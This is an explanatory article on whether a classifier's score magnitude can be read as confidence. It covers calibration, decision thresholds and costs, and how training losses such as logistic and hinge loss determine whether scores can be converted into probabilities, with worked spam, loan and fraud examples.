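# Reading the size of a classifier's score as confidence

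## From a score to a label: the basic terms

Binary classification is the task of sorting inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or tumours and healthy tissue. A program that does this is a binary classifier. Most binary classifiers compute a real number for the input, called the score, and then compare it with a cut-off to get a label. The score is no longer needed once the label is chosen, but people rarely discard it. An email that scores 9 seems more certain to be spam than one that scores 0.2, so people naturally read the size of the score as a degree of certainty.

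The size of a classifier's score is sometimes a sound measure of confidence. Often it measures something else, or measures confidence on the wrong scale. For example, a message that appears to have a 98% chance of being spam can belong to a group in which only 88% of messages are spam. We need a few terms to tell these cases apart, and we can introduce them with a very small mail filter.

### A filter with three words

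Suppose a filter counts how often the words "winner", "free" and "meeting" occur in a message. Write x for the list of three counts. The filter multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the products (the sum is written w·x) and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b = 2·(winner) + 1·(free) − 2·(meeting) − 1

The weights here are invented. A real filter would learn them from correctly labeled messages, a process called training. The number f(x) is the score, and the sign rule turns it into a label, which is +1 (spam) if f(x) is above zero and −1 (legitimate) if it is below.

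| Message | winner | free | meeting | Score f(x) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

Much more elaborate classifiers follow the same pattern. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, can use a far more complicated formula for f(x), but it still predicts the label from the sign of f(x) (Lin, Lin and Weng, *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*).

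Message C scores exactly zero, where the sign rule gives no answer, so someone has to choose a convention. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, classifiers assign the positive class only to scores strictly above zero, but outlier detectors count a score of exactly zero as normal. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, by contrast treats a message that exactly reaches the cut-off as spam, according to its *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The choice rarely matters when scores run to many decimals, but it often does with whole-number scores like those in the table.

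### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the cut-off between the two labels, and it need not be zero. SpamAssassin adds up points for every rule that a message matches, and its default threshold is 5.0. Subtracting 5 from every total would move the threshold to zero without changing any labels. Likewise, in the toy filter, raising the threshold from 0 to t gives the same labels as lowering b by t.

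Raise the toy threshold to 1.5 and message B becomes legitimate. If B was a newsletter that its recipient wanted, the change has removed a false positive, a legitimate message marked as spam. If B was junk, the change has created a false negative, a spam message that gets through. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* defines a rate for each: false positives as a share of all legitimate mail, and false negatives as a share of all spam. One of the filter's developers published both rates at several thresholds in jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008):

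| Threshold | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
| 5.0 | 0.06% | 1.49% |

As one column falls, the other rises, because a higher threshold can only move messages out of the spam pile. The default of 5.0 is far from the point where the two rates are equal. The developers chose it because they consider a lost legitimate message much worse than a missed spam, and the SpamAssassin manual advises internet providers to raise it to 8.0 or 10.0. Doctors screening for tumours have the opposite priority. A missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up test, so in the example in scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, it makes sense to flag patients whose probability of cancer is well below one half.

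### Magnitude, margin and probability

The magnitude of a score is its absolute value, |f(x)|. Messages A and D both have magnitude 4, on opposite sides of the threshold. The margin is the true label times the score, y·f(x), so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Message A's margin is 4 if it is spam, but −4 if it is a genuine letter about a raffle prize, in which case the filter has made a mistake with a large magnitude. Anyone can compute the magnitude for a new message, but computing the margin requires the true label, which isn't known yet.

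Neither quantity is a probability. The relevant probability is η(x), the conditional probability that the label is +1 given the input x. Many messages contain "free" twice and neither of the other two words, as B does. Some are junk, and some are shop newsletters that people signed up for. If 70% are junk, then η(x) = 0.7 for all of them, and "spam" is the best available label even though it is wrong for 30% of them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points to the basic difficulty that nobody ever observes η(x). In the spam example, we see only each message's label.

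Scores range over all real numbers while probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so comparing them takes a conversion. The usual one goes through the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, or four to one. The logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), is the log-odds, and it runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Setting s = log(p/(1−p)) and solving for p gives the logistic function, which converts log-odds back into a probability:

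σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

| Log-odds s | Odds | Probability σ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.98 |

Changing the sign of the log-odds changes the probability from p to 1 − p. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.88, so log-odds of −2 correspond to 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5, so if a score equals the log-odds of η(x), the sign rule picks the more likely class.

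The logistic function accepts any real number, so it turns message A's score of 4 into 0.98 whether or not that score has anything to do with log-odds. Confidence, the probability someone assigns to a prediction being right, is then σ(|f(x)|), which is 0.98 for both A's label and D's. This number can always be computed, but its accuracy has to be checked against data.

Accuracy of this kind matters in practice because a user can choose a threshold from accurate probabilities. Suppose losing a legitimate message is four times as bad as having to read a spam message. For a message with spam probability p, blocking it costs 4(1−p) on average and delivering it costs p, so blocking is better when p is above 4/5. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule: the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive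 and one false negative. On the log-odds scale, 0.8 becomes log 4, or about 1.39, so a user who trusted the toy scores would block A and deliver B. If the costs changed, the user could calculate a new threshold without new data. This method fails if messages given a probability of 0.8 are spam only 60% of the time.

### What it means to be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the messages that get a 70% chance of spam, 70% are spam, and the same goes for every other value. Writing p(x) for the probability that the classifier assigns to input x, the condition is

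P(y = +1 | p(x) = s) = s

for every value s that the classifier produces. A classifier is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies (0.98 where the frequency is 0.88) and underconfident if they are less extreme. A reliability diagram, which plots frequency against assigned probability, makes either fault visible.

The formula conditions on p(x), the classifier's score, not on x itself. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of messages, and a single message can neither confirm nor refute it. It is also a much weaker requirement than getting η(x) right. If 40% of all mail is spam, a filter that assigns 0.4 to every message is perfectly calibrated but useless. Gopalan and Hu use this example of always predicting the average to show that calibration cannot be the only requirement for a predictor. They also note that two calibrated forecasters can give 60%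 and 30% chances of rain for the same day without contradiction, since each averages over a different set of days.

Calibration is still useful, because someone who must decide from p(x) alone is justified in using the same cost-based threshold for a calibrated p(x) as for η(x).

### Right labels, right order, wrong probabilities

There are at least three things to check about a classifier. Accuracy is the share of labels that are right at a given threshold. Ranking concerns only order, such as whether spam tends to score higher than legitimate mail. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen spam message outscores a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. Prati and Johari (2026) observe in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the methods for evaluating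 these three properties developed largely in isolation. The vocabulary supports this, since they use "discrimination" for measures computed from the final labels, while medical statisticians usually use it for ranking.

A classifier can have the best possible accuracy and ranking and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose the toy filter's scores really are the log-odds of η(x), so that 88% of messages scoring 2 are spam. Now suppose we double all the weights and the constant, to 4, 2, −4 and −2. Every score doubles, but the signs and the order of the scores stay the same, so the labels and the ranking don't change. No other filter working from these three word counts could beat the doubled one on accuracy or AUC. Its probabilities, however, are now wrong nearly everywhere. A message with one "winner" and one "free" used to score 2 and now scores 4, which the logistic function converts to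 0.98. In a thousand such messages, a user would expect about 18 legitimate ones but would find about 119.

Halving each score before applying the logistic function would correct the probabilities. This is a simple calibration map, a function fitted after training that turns scores into probabilities without changing the classifier. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, is the classic example. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states as a proposition that a map which never reverses the order of two scores cannot raise the AUC, which measures ranking. Labels can still change a little, because a map may move the score at which the probability passes 0.5, and *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018) therefore allows for some improvement in accuracy.

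Calibration tends to improve accuracy very little in practice. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five calibration maps to 21 kinds of classifier on a suite of real data sets. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual outcome shrinks. The most effective map cut log loss by 14% on average, though two of the five made it worse. On average, no map raised accuracy by more than about 0.008%, and AUC changed by less than one percent.

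Good labels and good ranking are therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate, but researchers often report only how well a model labels and ranks. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models were reported with a measure of discrimination and only 36% with a measure of calibration. It also gives a medical example of a model that ranks patients correctly by risk but consistently overestimates each patient's risk.

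### Why the calibration set must be separate

In the toy example, we knew the right correction in advance because we started from the true log-odds. In practice, someone has to estimate it from labelled cases, by looking at how often messages with a given score turn out to be spam. The cases that trained the classifier are the wrong ones to use for this, even though they are the obvious choice.

Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the training labels, including any accidental patterns in them. Suppose the filter uses thousands of words instead of three, and "trombone" appears in one spam message in the training data but in no legitimate ones. The word may get a large positive weight, and that message will score well above zero because of a coincidence that will not recur. With enough such coincidences, the filter may label every training message correctly. A calibration map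 fitted to the training scores will then assign probabilities close to 1 to any new message that scores slightly above zero, because every training message above zero was spam. Some of those new messages will be legitimate, so the map creates the overconfidence it was meant to correct. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* describes the general result that a map fitted to training scores gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be.

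The remedy is a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases kept out of training and used only to learn how scores relate to frequencies. Because the classifier wasn't trained on these cases, their scores behave like the scores of new mail. Tuning a threshold also requires cases kept out of training. Checking the finished map from scores to frequencies requires another batch that wasn't used in training or calibration, so Manokhin and Grønhaug split their data into three parts.

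Holding cases back leaves the classifier fewer to learn from. Cross-validation reduces this loss. The user splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, each on four of the parts, so that every case gets a score from a classifier trained without it. The user can then fit the map to all the scores and train the final classifier on all the data. With a plain split, the loss remains and makes comparisons harder to interpret. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that when a calibrated classifier does worse than the original in their own results, the cause may be the map or the smaller training set.

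## Why the size of the score is read as certainty

Many people who use a classifier never fit a calibration map, because the raw score already looks like a measure of certainty. Software and teaching material encourage this. The scikit-learn manual pages for *LogisticRegression* and *sklearn.svm.LinearSVC*, a support vector machine, both describe the function that returns raw scores with the words "Predict confidence scores for samples". Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College call the absolute value of the margin the "confidence" in the predicted label. The tutorial *How to compute confidence measure for SVM classifiers* (2015) calls a support vector machine's prediction with a score of −1.0 "very confident" and describes a point with a score of 0.2 as close to the boundary, then warns that the score is not a probability. Some advice on programmers' forums omits this warning and tells people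 to pass the raw score through the logistic function to get a confidence between 0 and 1.

A score of −1.0 is hard to interpret on its own, because it may belong to the least clear-cut negative case in the training data. Training a support vector machine means looking for weights that, as far as possible, give every training case a margin of at least 1 (scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* gives the full formula). If a boundary separates the two classes cleanly, the training cases nearest to it have scores of exactly +1 and −1.

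Still, there are real arguments for the reading, and each of them supports something.

### Distance to the boundary

The boundary of a linear classifier is the set of points where f(x) = 0. With two features it is a line, and with more it is a plane or hyperplane. The shortest way to the boundary runs along the direction of the weights w, and each unit of movement in that direction changes the score by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A point with score f(x) is therefore this far from the boundary:

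|f(x)| / ‖w‖

The toy mail filter has weights 2, 1 and −2, so ‖w‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Message A, with a score of 4, lies 4/3 from the boundary, and message B, with a score of 1, lies 1/3 from it.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes a point's distance from the decision boundary as a way to assess confidence in a linear support vector machine. Rüping explains the reasoning in a technical report, *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*. A small random change to the input can easily push a nearby point across the boundary but will hardly ever do so to a distant one, so the distant point's label should be more trustworthy.

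When a message lies far from the boundary, a small change to it would not alter its label, but the label can still be wrong. Suppose that one in ten messages full of "winner" and "free" comes from a lottery that the recipient really plays. A classifier that labels all of these messages spam is wrong about one in ten of them, however far they lie from the boundary.

To get a probability from the distance, we have to assume something about where errors come from. Suppose the boundary is exactly right and the only errors come from normally distributed measurement noise with standard deviation s, which is not recorded in the classifier's weights. If all true positions are equally likely beforehand, a point measured at distance 1 has a 98% chance of being on the correct side when s = 0.5, but only a 69% chance when s = 2.

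One advantage of distance over the raw score is that it stays the same when w and the constant b are multiplied by the same positive number. This scaling leaves the separating hyperplane where it is (Pomona College slides, 2025) and changes ‖w‖ by the same factor as the score. The probability does change. Doubling the toy filter's weights and constant raised it from 0.88 to 0.98, and other positive multipliers could give any value between 0.5 and 1. scikit-learn's developers used to describe the confidence score as "the signed distance" to the hyperplane, which is true only if ‖w‖ is 1. They now describe it as "proportional to the signed distance".

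However, the distance depends on the units of the features. For example, a tumour classifier might have a weight of 0.6 per centimetre of diameter and 0.8 per decade of the patient's age. Then ‖w‖ = 1, so a patient with a score of 1 lies at distance 1. If we record age in years instead, the second weight becomes 0.08 and ‖w‖ falls to about 0.61. The patient's score and label stay the same, but the distance becomes 1.65. No choice of units is the natural one, because the distance combines centimetres with years.

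For a fixed linear classifier, changing the units multiplies every distance by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Retraining a support vector machine in the new units can change the order, because the widest gap between the classes in one set of units may not be the widest in another. The scikit-learn guide therefore recommends putting all features on a comparable scale before training.

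The geometry is harder to interpret in a nonlinear support vector machine. Its kernel in effect moves the data into a space with many more dimensions, and the boundary is flat only in that space. Rüping notes that the score reflects distance there, and that the argument from small changes works only if the mapping between the two spaces is continuous. Even then, equal distances in the new space can correspond to very different changes in the original measurements.

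### Larger scores and fewer errors

A more modest argument, which doesn't rely on distances, is that predictions with larger |f(x)| should be wrong less often. Rüping uses this to justify looking for a function that turns scores into probabilities and, following Platt, expects the function to be monotonic, meaning that a higher score never gets a lower probability of the positive class.

If spam becomes more frequent as the score rises, we can use the scores to rank messages by how likely they are to be spam, but we can't work out the spam frequency at each score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 might correspond to frequencies of 60%, 65% and 70%, or of 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

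Even if a higher score means that a message is more likely to be spam, a larger magnitude doesn't necessarily mean that the label is more likely to be right. Suppose that 60% of messages scoring +2 are spam, and 5% of those scoring −1. The label is then right 95% of the time at −1 but only 60% of the time at +2. We can compare magnitudes across the threshold only if scores of equal magnitude on either side are about equally likely to give the right label, which is unlikely when one class is rare.

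Rüping also gives a reason to doubt the order of a support vector machine's scores. Once a training case has a margin above 1, it adds nothing to the penalty that training minimizes, so training does not enforce any particular order among such cases. The order is therefore least justified among the largest scores, which people trust most.

### Borrowing from logistic regression

Logistic regression is the best case for the reading. It is a linear classifier built on the assumption that

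log( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

where p is the model's probability of the positive class. The score is the model's log-odds by construction, and σ(f(x)) recovers p. The scale is no longer arbitrary either, because training chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and doubling them would generally make those labels less probable.

The equation only guarantees that the score is the model's estimate of the log-odds. If the true log-odds are not a linear function of the features, the model's probabilities can be wrong.

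The argument also does not carry over to other classifiers, though it is easy to see why people extend it to them. A linear support vector machine computes its score from the same formula, w·x + b, and scikit-learn uses the same function name for both kinds of score. But the training differs, and only some training penalties lead to log-odds.

In *Sparse Probabilistic Classifiers*, Hérault and Grandvalet (2007) object to using the scores of support vector machines as confidence measures, writing that "there is no theoretical argument sustaining this practice". They rely mainly on a result by Bartlett and Tewari that the conditional probability η(x) cannot be recovered unambiguously from such a classifier except at the decision boundary. Training determines whether η(x) is above or below one half, but not necessarily whether it is 0.6 or 0.99. They advise anyone who needs to assess uncertainty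 to use a classifier that estimates probabilities instead.

Although the objection rules out a guarantee, the scores may still carry useful information in practice, and Rüping's experiments suggest that they do. He compared several ways of turning the scores of a support vector machine into probabilities, using 11 data sets with between 106 and 10,000 cases. These included a fixed S-shaped curve, much like the forum advice, and Platt scaling, the fitted version of that curve. He also included kernel logistic regression, which can draw curved boundaries. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

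| Method | Linear boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, fixed curve | 0.0975 | 0.0946 |
| Support vector machine, fitted curve | 0.0912 | 0.0770 |
| Kernel logistic regression | 0.1000 | 0.0748 |

With curved boundaries, the fitted probabilities came close to those of logistic regression, which suggests that the scores contain information about η(x). The fixed curve lost some of that information. The fitted curve had significantly lower log loss than the fixed one on 8 of the 11 data sets with linear boundaries and on 9 with curved ones, and its log loss was never significantly higher.

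In the linear column, logistic regression had a higher average error than the fixed curve because of a few data sets. When Rüping ranked the methods separately on each data set, logistic regression did about as well as the fitted curve and clearly better than the fixed one. So being built to produce log-odds helps on most data, but it doesn't make logistic regression's scores reliable where the model fits badly.

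### Uses that need only an order

For many purposes it doesn't matter that the numbers are wrong. SVDS's *The Basics of Classifier Evaluation* describes a team that investigates possible card fraud and can check 100 transactions a day. The team sorts transactions by score and works down from the top. On a short-staffed day it gets through 66, and after hiring four temporary workers it gets much further down the same list. Any increasing transformation of the scores would produce the same list. Labels without scores would be far less useful, and if fraud is rare they could be useless. As Rüping remarks, the most accurate classifier may then be one that labels every transaction as legitimate.

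Referring doubtful cases to a person also relies on the order of the scores. In selective classification, the program keeps the cases whose confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to someone such as a doctor. Liang and colleagues judge such systems by coverage, the share of cases the program keeps, and selection risk, its error rate on those cases. Both depend only on how the confidence measure orders the cases. A hospital can choose the cut-off by trying several on labelled cases, without knowing what probability a score of 3 corresponds to.

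The fraud team sorts by f(x) to find the most likely frauds, while the hospital sorts by |f(x)| to find the least certain labels. The hospital therefore also needs scores on the two sides of the threshold to be comparable.

With two classes, multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves both orders intact. With three or more classes, this is no longer true of the most common confidence measure. Such classifiers usually compute one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(zᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. People then take the largest of these probabilities as the confidence. Here are two invented images and a classifier with three classes:

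| | Scores | Largest softmax value | After doubling the scores | Gap between top two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 5, 4, 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Image Q | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.5 |

Doubling the scores changes neither label, but it reverses which image seems more certain. P has one close rival, and Q has two more distant ones. At the original scale, Q's two rivals together have more probability than P's one. Doubling reduces the probability of the more distant rivals by a larger factor, so Q's two then have less than P's one. With only two classes, the largest softmax value is σ of the single gap between the scores, so no reversal can happen.

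Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by taking the best possible linear classifier for four overlapping clouds of points and multiplying its scores by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the error rate at a given coverage changed, so rescaling alone could make a softmax-based measure look better or worse. They propose using the gap between the top two scores instead, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the gaps.

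They also write that no scale between the extremes is canonical. In their example, though, multiplying the scores by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, makes the softmax values equal to the true probabilities, because the clouds are normal distributions with variance 0.15 and equally long mean vectors. Nobody could find this number from the scores alone.

### Uses that need a probability

Order stops being enough when someone has to weigh the chance of an error against its cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the general threshold behind the earlier spam example. Let p be the probability of the positive class, and let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing. The positive label is at least as good on average when

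(1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A worked example in scikit-learn concerns loans, with bad credit as the positive class. Granting a loan to a bad customer costs five times as much as refusing a good one. With c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 5, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of bad credit is at least 1/6, or about 17%. (A comment in the scikit-learn code mentions 1/5, which is the ratio of the two costs and not the threshold.)

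The sign rule predicts good credit for an applicant with a score of −1. If the score is the log-odds, the probability of bad credit is σ(−1) = 0.27, so granting the loan costs 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 on average, refusing it costs 0.73, and the bank should refuse. Doubling the classifier's weights changes the score to −2 and lowers the apparent probability to 0.12. Granting the loan now seems to cost 0.60 and refusing it 0.88, so the bank grants it. Rescaling the scores changes this decision, although it would make no difference at a threshold of one half.

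In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises how these loan costs are counted, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is. A better table would have zero for every refusal, a loss of 5 for a bad loan and a gain of 1 for a good one. This change alters the bank's total but leaves the threshold at 1/6, because the threshold depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same applicant.

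The bank can take costs into account without accurate probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest cost. Ling and Sheng point out that this requires only an accurate ranking. Elkan recommends much the same for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme even though their ranking tends to be right. The method works well if the costs are the same for every case and don't change.

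Often they are not. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment loses its full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. For a payment of x dollars, wrongly refusing is then worse than approving by 20 + 0.02x, and wrongly approving is worse than refusing by 20 + x. The cost-based threshold changes with the amount:

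| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 4% |

A payment with a 10% chance of fraud should go through if it is for $100 but not if it is for $1,000. Ranking payments by fraud score is not enough to decide which to approve, because the riskier of two payments may be the one to approve. Probabilities are also necessary for combining classifiers. Rüping mentions systems that compare a support vector machine's prediction with those of other programs. A score of 2 from one program can't be compared with a score of 2 from another unless both are on a common scale.

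### Scores or bad probabilities?

People who work with classifiers disagree about what to call an output that lies between 0 and 1 but does not match observed frequencies. Some call it only a "score", never a probability, because users can sort by it but shouldn't multiply it by a cost. scikit-learn uses similar terminology. In its glossary, one function returns a "soft" score and another returns probability estimates, and only classifiers that can make probabilistic predictions have the second function.

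Others reply that a bad probability is still a probability. If a weather forecaster says 90% when it rains half the time, we can call the forecast poor because we take it as a statement about how often it rains. The rules of probability can also sometimes correct a bad probability. Suppose that 10% of mail is spam, but someone trains a filter on a mixture that is half spam. The filter's outputs will be much too high for real mail. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, provided that spam and legitimate mail each look the same in both settings. Here the formula divides the odds by 9, so an output of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, becomes 0.5, or even odds.

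The second view is convincing for a filter like this one, because its output was a probability for a different population and we know which assumption to correct. It is much less convincing for a support vector machine whose score someone has put through the logistic function. That number also lies between 0 and 1, but no assumption about probabilities went into it, so there is none to correct. We can learn only from labelled cases how often cases with that score belong to the class.

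## How the training loss fixes what the size can mean

Support vector machines and logistic regression minimise different penalties in training, and the penalty determines whether η(x) can be calculated from the score, even with unlimited data.

The obvious penalty is the number of wrong labels. For many kinds of classifier, however, no practical algorithm can find the weights that make the fewest mistakes, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, explain. Training therefore minimises a more convenient function of the margin, called the loss. Writing v for the margin y·f(x), these are four common choices:

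| Loss | φ(v) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−v)) | Logistic regression |
| Exponential | exp(−v) | AdaBoost, which adds up many simple classifiers |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − v)² | A variant of the support vector machine |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | The standard support vector machine |

All four losses are large when the prediction is badly wrong and shrink as the margin grows. The two hinge losses reach zero at a margin of 1 and stay there, while the logistic and exponential losses keep falling but never reach zero.

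### The best score for one kind of message

Suppose we have unlimited labelled mail and a classifier flexible enough to give each kind of message its own score, whatever it gives the others. Consider all the messages with the same input x. A fraction η of them are spam. If they all score t, the spam has margin t and the legitimate mail has margin −t, so their average loss is

η·φ(t) + (1 − η)·φ(−t)

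Training settles on the t that makes this as small as possible. Where φ has a slope φ′, the minimum lies where the average loss is level:

η·φ′(t) = (1 − η)·φ′(−t)

We can think of the score as a balance between two pulls. Each spam message pulls it up with a force equal to the steepness of the loss at its margin, and each legitimate message pulls it down in the same way.

For the logistic loss, φ′(v) = −σ(−v), so the balance is η·σ(−t) = (1 − η)·σ(t). Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = exp(t), this gives exp(t) = η/(1 − η), and the best score is the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)).

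For the exponential loss, φ′(v) = −exp(−v). The expected loss is smallest when η·exp(−t) = (1 − η)·exp(t), so exp(2t) = η/(1 − η), and the best score t is half the log-odds.

For the squared hinge, φ′(v) = −2(1 − v) between −1 and 1, so the balance is η(1 − t) = (1 − η)(1 + t), which simplifies to t = 2η − 1.

The hinge loss has a corner at v = 1, so it is easier to look at the average loss directly. For t between −1 and 1 it is

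η(1 − t) + (1 − η)(1 + t) = 1 − (2η − 1)t

With η = 0.6 this is 1 − 0.2t, and with η = 0.95 it is 1 − 0.9t. Both lines slope downwards, so between −1 and 1 they are lowest at t = 1, where they equal 0.8 and 0.1. Above 1, the loss on spam stays at zero while the loss on legitimate messages keeps growing, so the average is (1 − η)(1 + t), which rises with t. Below −1, the average is η(1 − t), which falls as t rises towards −1. The best score is therefore 1 for both kinds of message, although one is 95% likely to be spam and the other only 60%. When η is below one half, the best score is −1. At exactly one half, the line is flat and every score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

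| Loss | Best score t | η = 0.6 | η = 0.95 | Conversion back to η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.41 | 2.94 | σ(t) |
| Exponential | ½·log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 1.47 | σ(2t) |
| Squared hinge | 2η − 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | (t + 1)/2 |
| Hinge | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | None |

This is why it is bad advice to pass raw scores through the logistic function regardless of the training loss. For messages that are spam 95% of the time, the function turns the best scores under logistic, exponential, squared and hinge loss into 0.95, 0.81, 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. The best hinge score also becomes 0.73 for messages that are spam 60% of the time.

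All four losses give the best score the right sign, which is why a support vector machine can label as well as any other classifier. Bartlett and colleagues call such losses "classification-calibrated", though the property has nothing to do with accurate probabilities. They prove that a convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards) has this property exactly when it has a negative slope at v = 0 and no corner there. One of their counterexamples is exp(−2v) for margins up to zero and exp(−v) above. Its corner at zero makes the best score exactly 0 for every η from 1/3 to 2/3, so the score has no sign to determine the label. The hinge loss has its corner at v = 1, which similarly gives different probabilities the same best score, but the sign of that score still gives the right label.

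As η approaches 1, the best logistic and exponential scores grow without limit, while the best squared hinge score only approaches 1. In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) counts this against the logistic loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, and the only available models give heads a probability of 1 or 0.1. The first model is much closer to the truth, but its logistic loss becomes infinite the first time the coin lands tails, so minimizing the loss over enough tosses will select the second. The example is artificial, but a real classifier's logistic loss also grows without limit as it becomes more certain of a wrong label.

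### When a score can become a probability

The conversions in the table are cases of a general rule. A penalty on stated probabilities is proper if its expected value is lowest when someone states the true probability. The losses above are penalties on scores, so we need a way to get from one to the other. A link function turns a probability into a score, and its inverse turns the score back into a probability. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, study losses that combine a penalty on probabilities with a link function. They prove that a differentiable loss φ(v) is equivalent to a proper penalty only if we convert scores with

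p = φ′(−t) / (φ′(−t) + φ′(t))

This is the balance condition solved for η. It determines the conversion from score to probability except where the loss is flat. Someone who trains with the exponential loss and then applies σ(t) instead of σ(2t) will get the wrong probabilities, however much data they train on.

The rule also shows which error in the probabilities each kind of training minimises. The logistic loss of a spam message, log(1 + exp(−t)), equals −log σ(t), so logistic regression minimises the log loss of the probability σ(t). For the squared hinge, substituting t = 2p − 1 into (1 − t)² gives 4(1 − p)². As long as scores stay between −1 and 1, training therefore minimises four times the mean squared error of the probability (t + 1)/2, the measure Rüping used in his comparison.

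No link function can recover probabilities from hinge-loss scores. Mey and Loog (2021), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, prove that a usable link needs different probabilities to have different best scores, but under the hinge loss 0.6 and 0.95 share the best score of 1. They also show that if we took the theory literally and worked back from score to probability, a score of 0.3 would mean that η is exactly one half, a score of 1.2 would mean certainty, and a score of exactly 1 could mean anything from one half upwards.

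We can watch the information disappear by rounding off the corner. Reid and Williamson consider the losses

φ(v) = log(1 + exp(α(1 − v))) / α

which come closer to the hinge loss as α grows. Every one of them has a link function. With α = 10, the best scores for η = 0.6 and η = 0.95 are 0.93 and 1.29. With α = 100, they are 0.993 and 1.029. In principle we could still tell the two cases apart, but an error of 0.04 in the score would be enough to confuse them. In the limit there is no gap left.

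### What the hinge loss offers in return

The usual reason for accepting this loss of information is that the hinge loss produces a more compact classifier. A support vector machine with a kernel computes its score from similarities to the training cases:

f(x) = a₁·k(x, x₁) + … + aₙ·k(x, xₙ) + b

Here k(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new input is to training case i. The size of the coefficient aᵢ is proportional to the steepness of the loss at that case's margin. If the margin is above 1, the hinge loss is flat, so the coefficient is zero and we can drop the case without changing any score. The cases with nonzero coefficients are called support vectors. A classifier with few support vectors is called sparse, and it computes scores faster.

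The number of support vectors depends on how mixed the labels are. Consider the messages around a point where η = 0.95. Their hinge scores are close to 1, so the 5% that are legitimate have margins close to −1. These are all support vectors, and each pulls the score down with a force of 1. A spam message scoring slightly below 1 pulls up with a force of 1, and one scoring slightly above 1 doesn't pull at all. To balance the legitimate messages, spam amounting to another 5% of the total must therefore lie just below 1. Support vectors then make up 10% of the messages.

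This is twice the 5% error rate of the best possible classifier here. Steinwart's *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* proves the general result that, with the widely used Gaussian kernel, the share of support vectors tends to twice the lowest possible error rate as the data grow. For the squared hinge, the share tends to the probability that an input's label is uncertain, meaning that η is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score for such an input, 2η − 1, is strictly between −1 and 1, so its margin is below 1 whichever label it has, and the squared hinge has a nonzero slope there.

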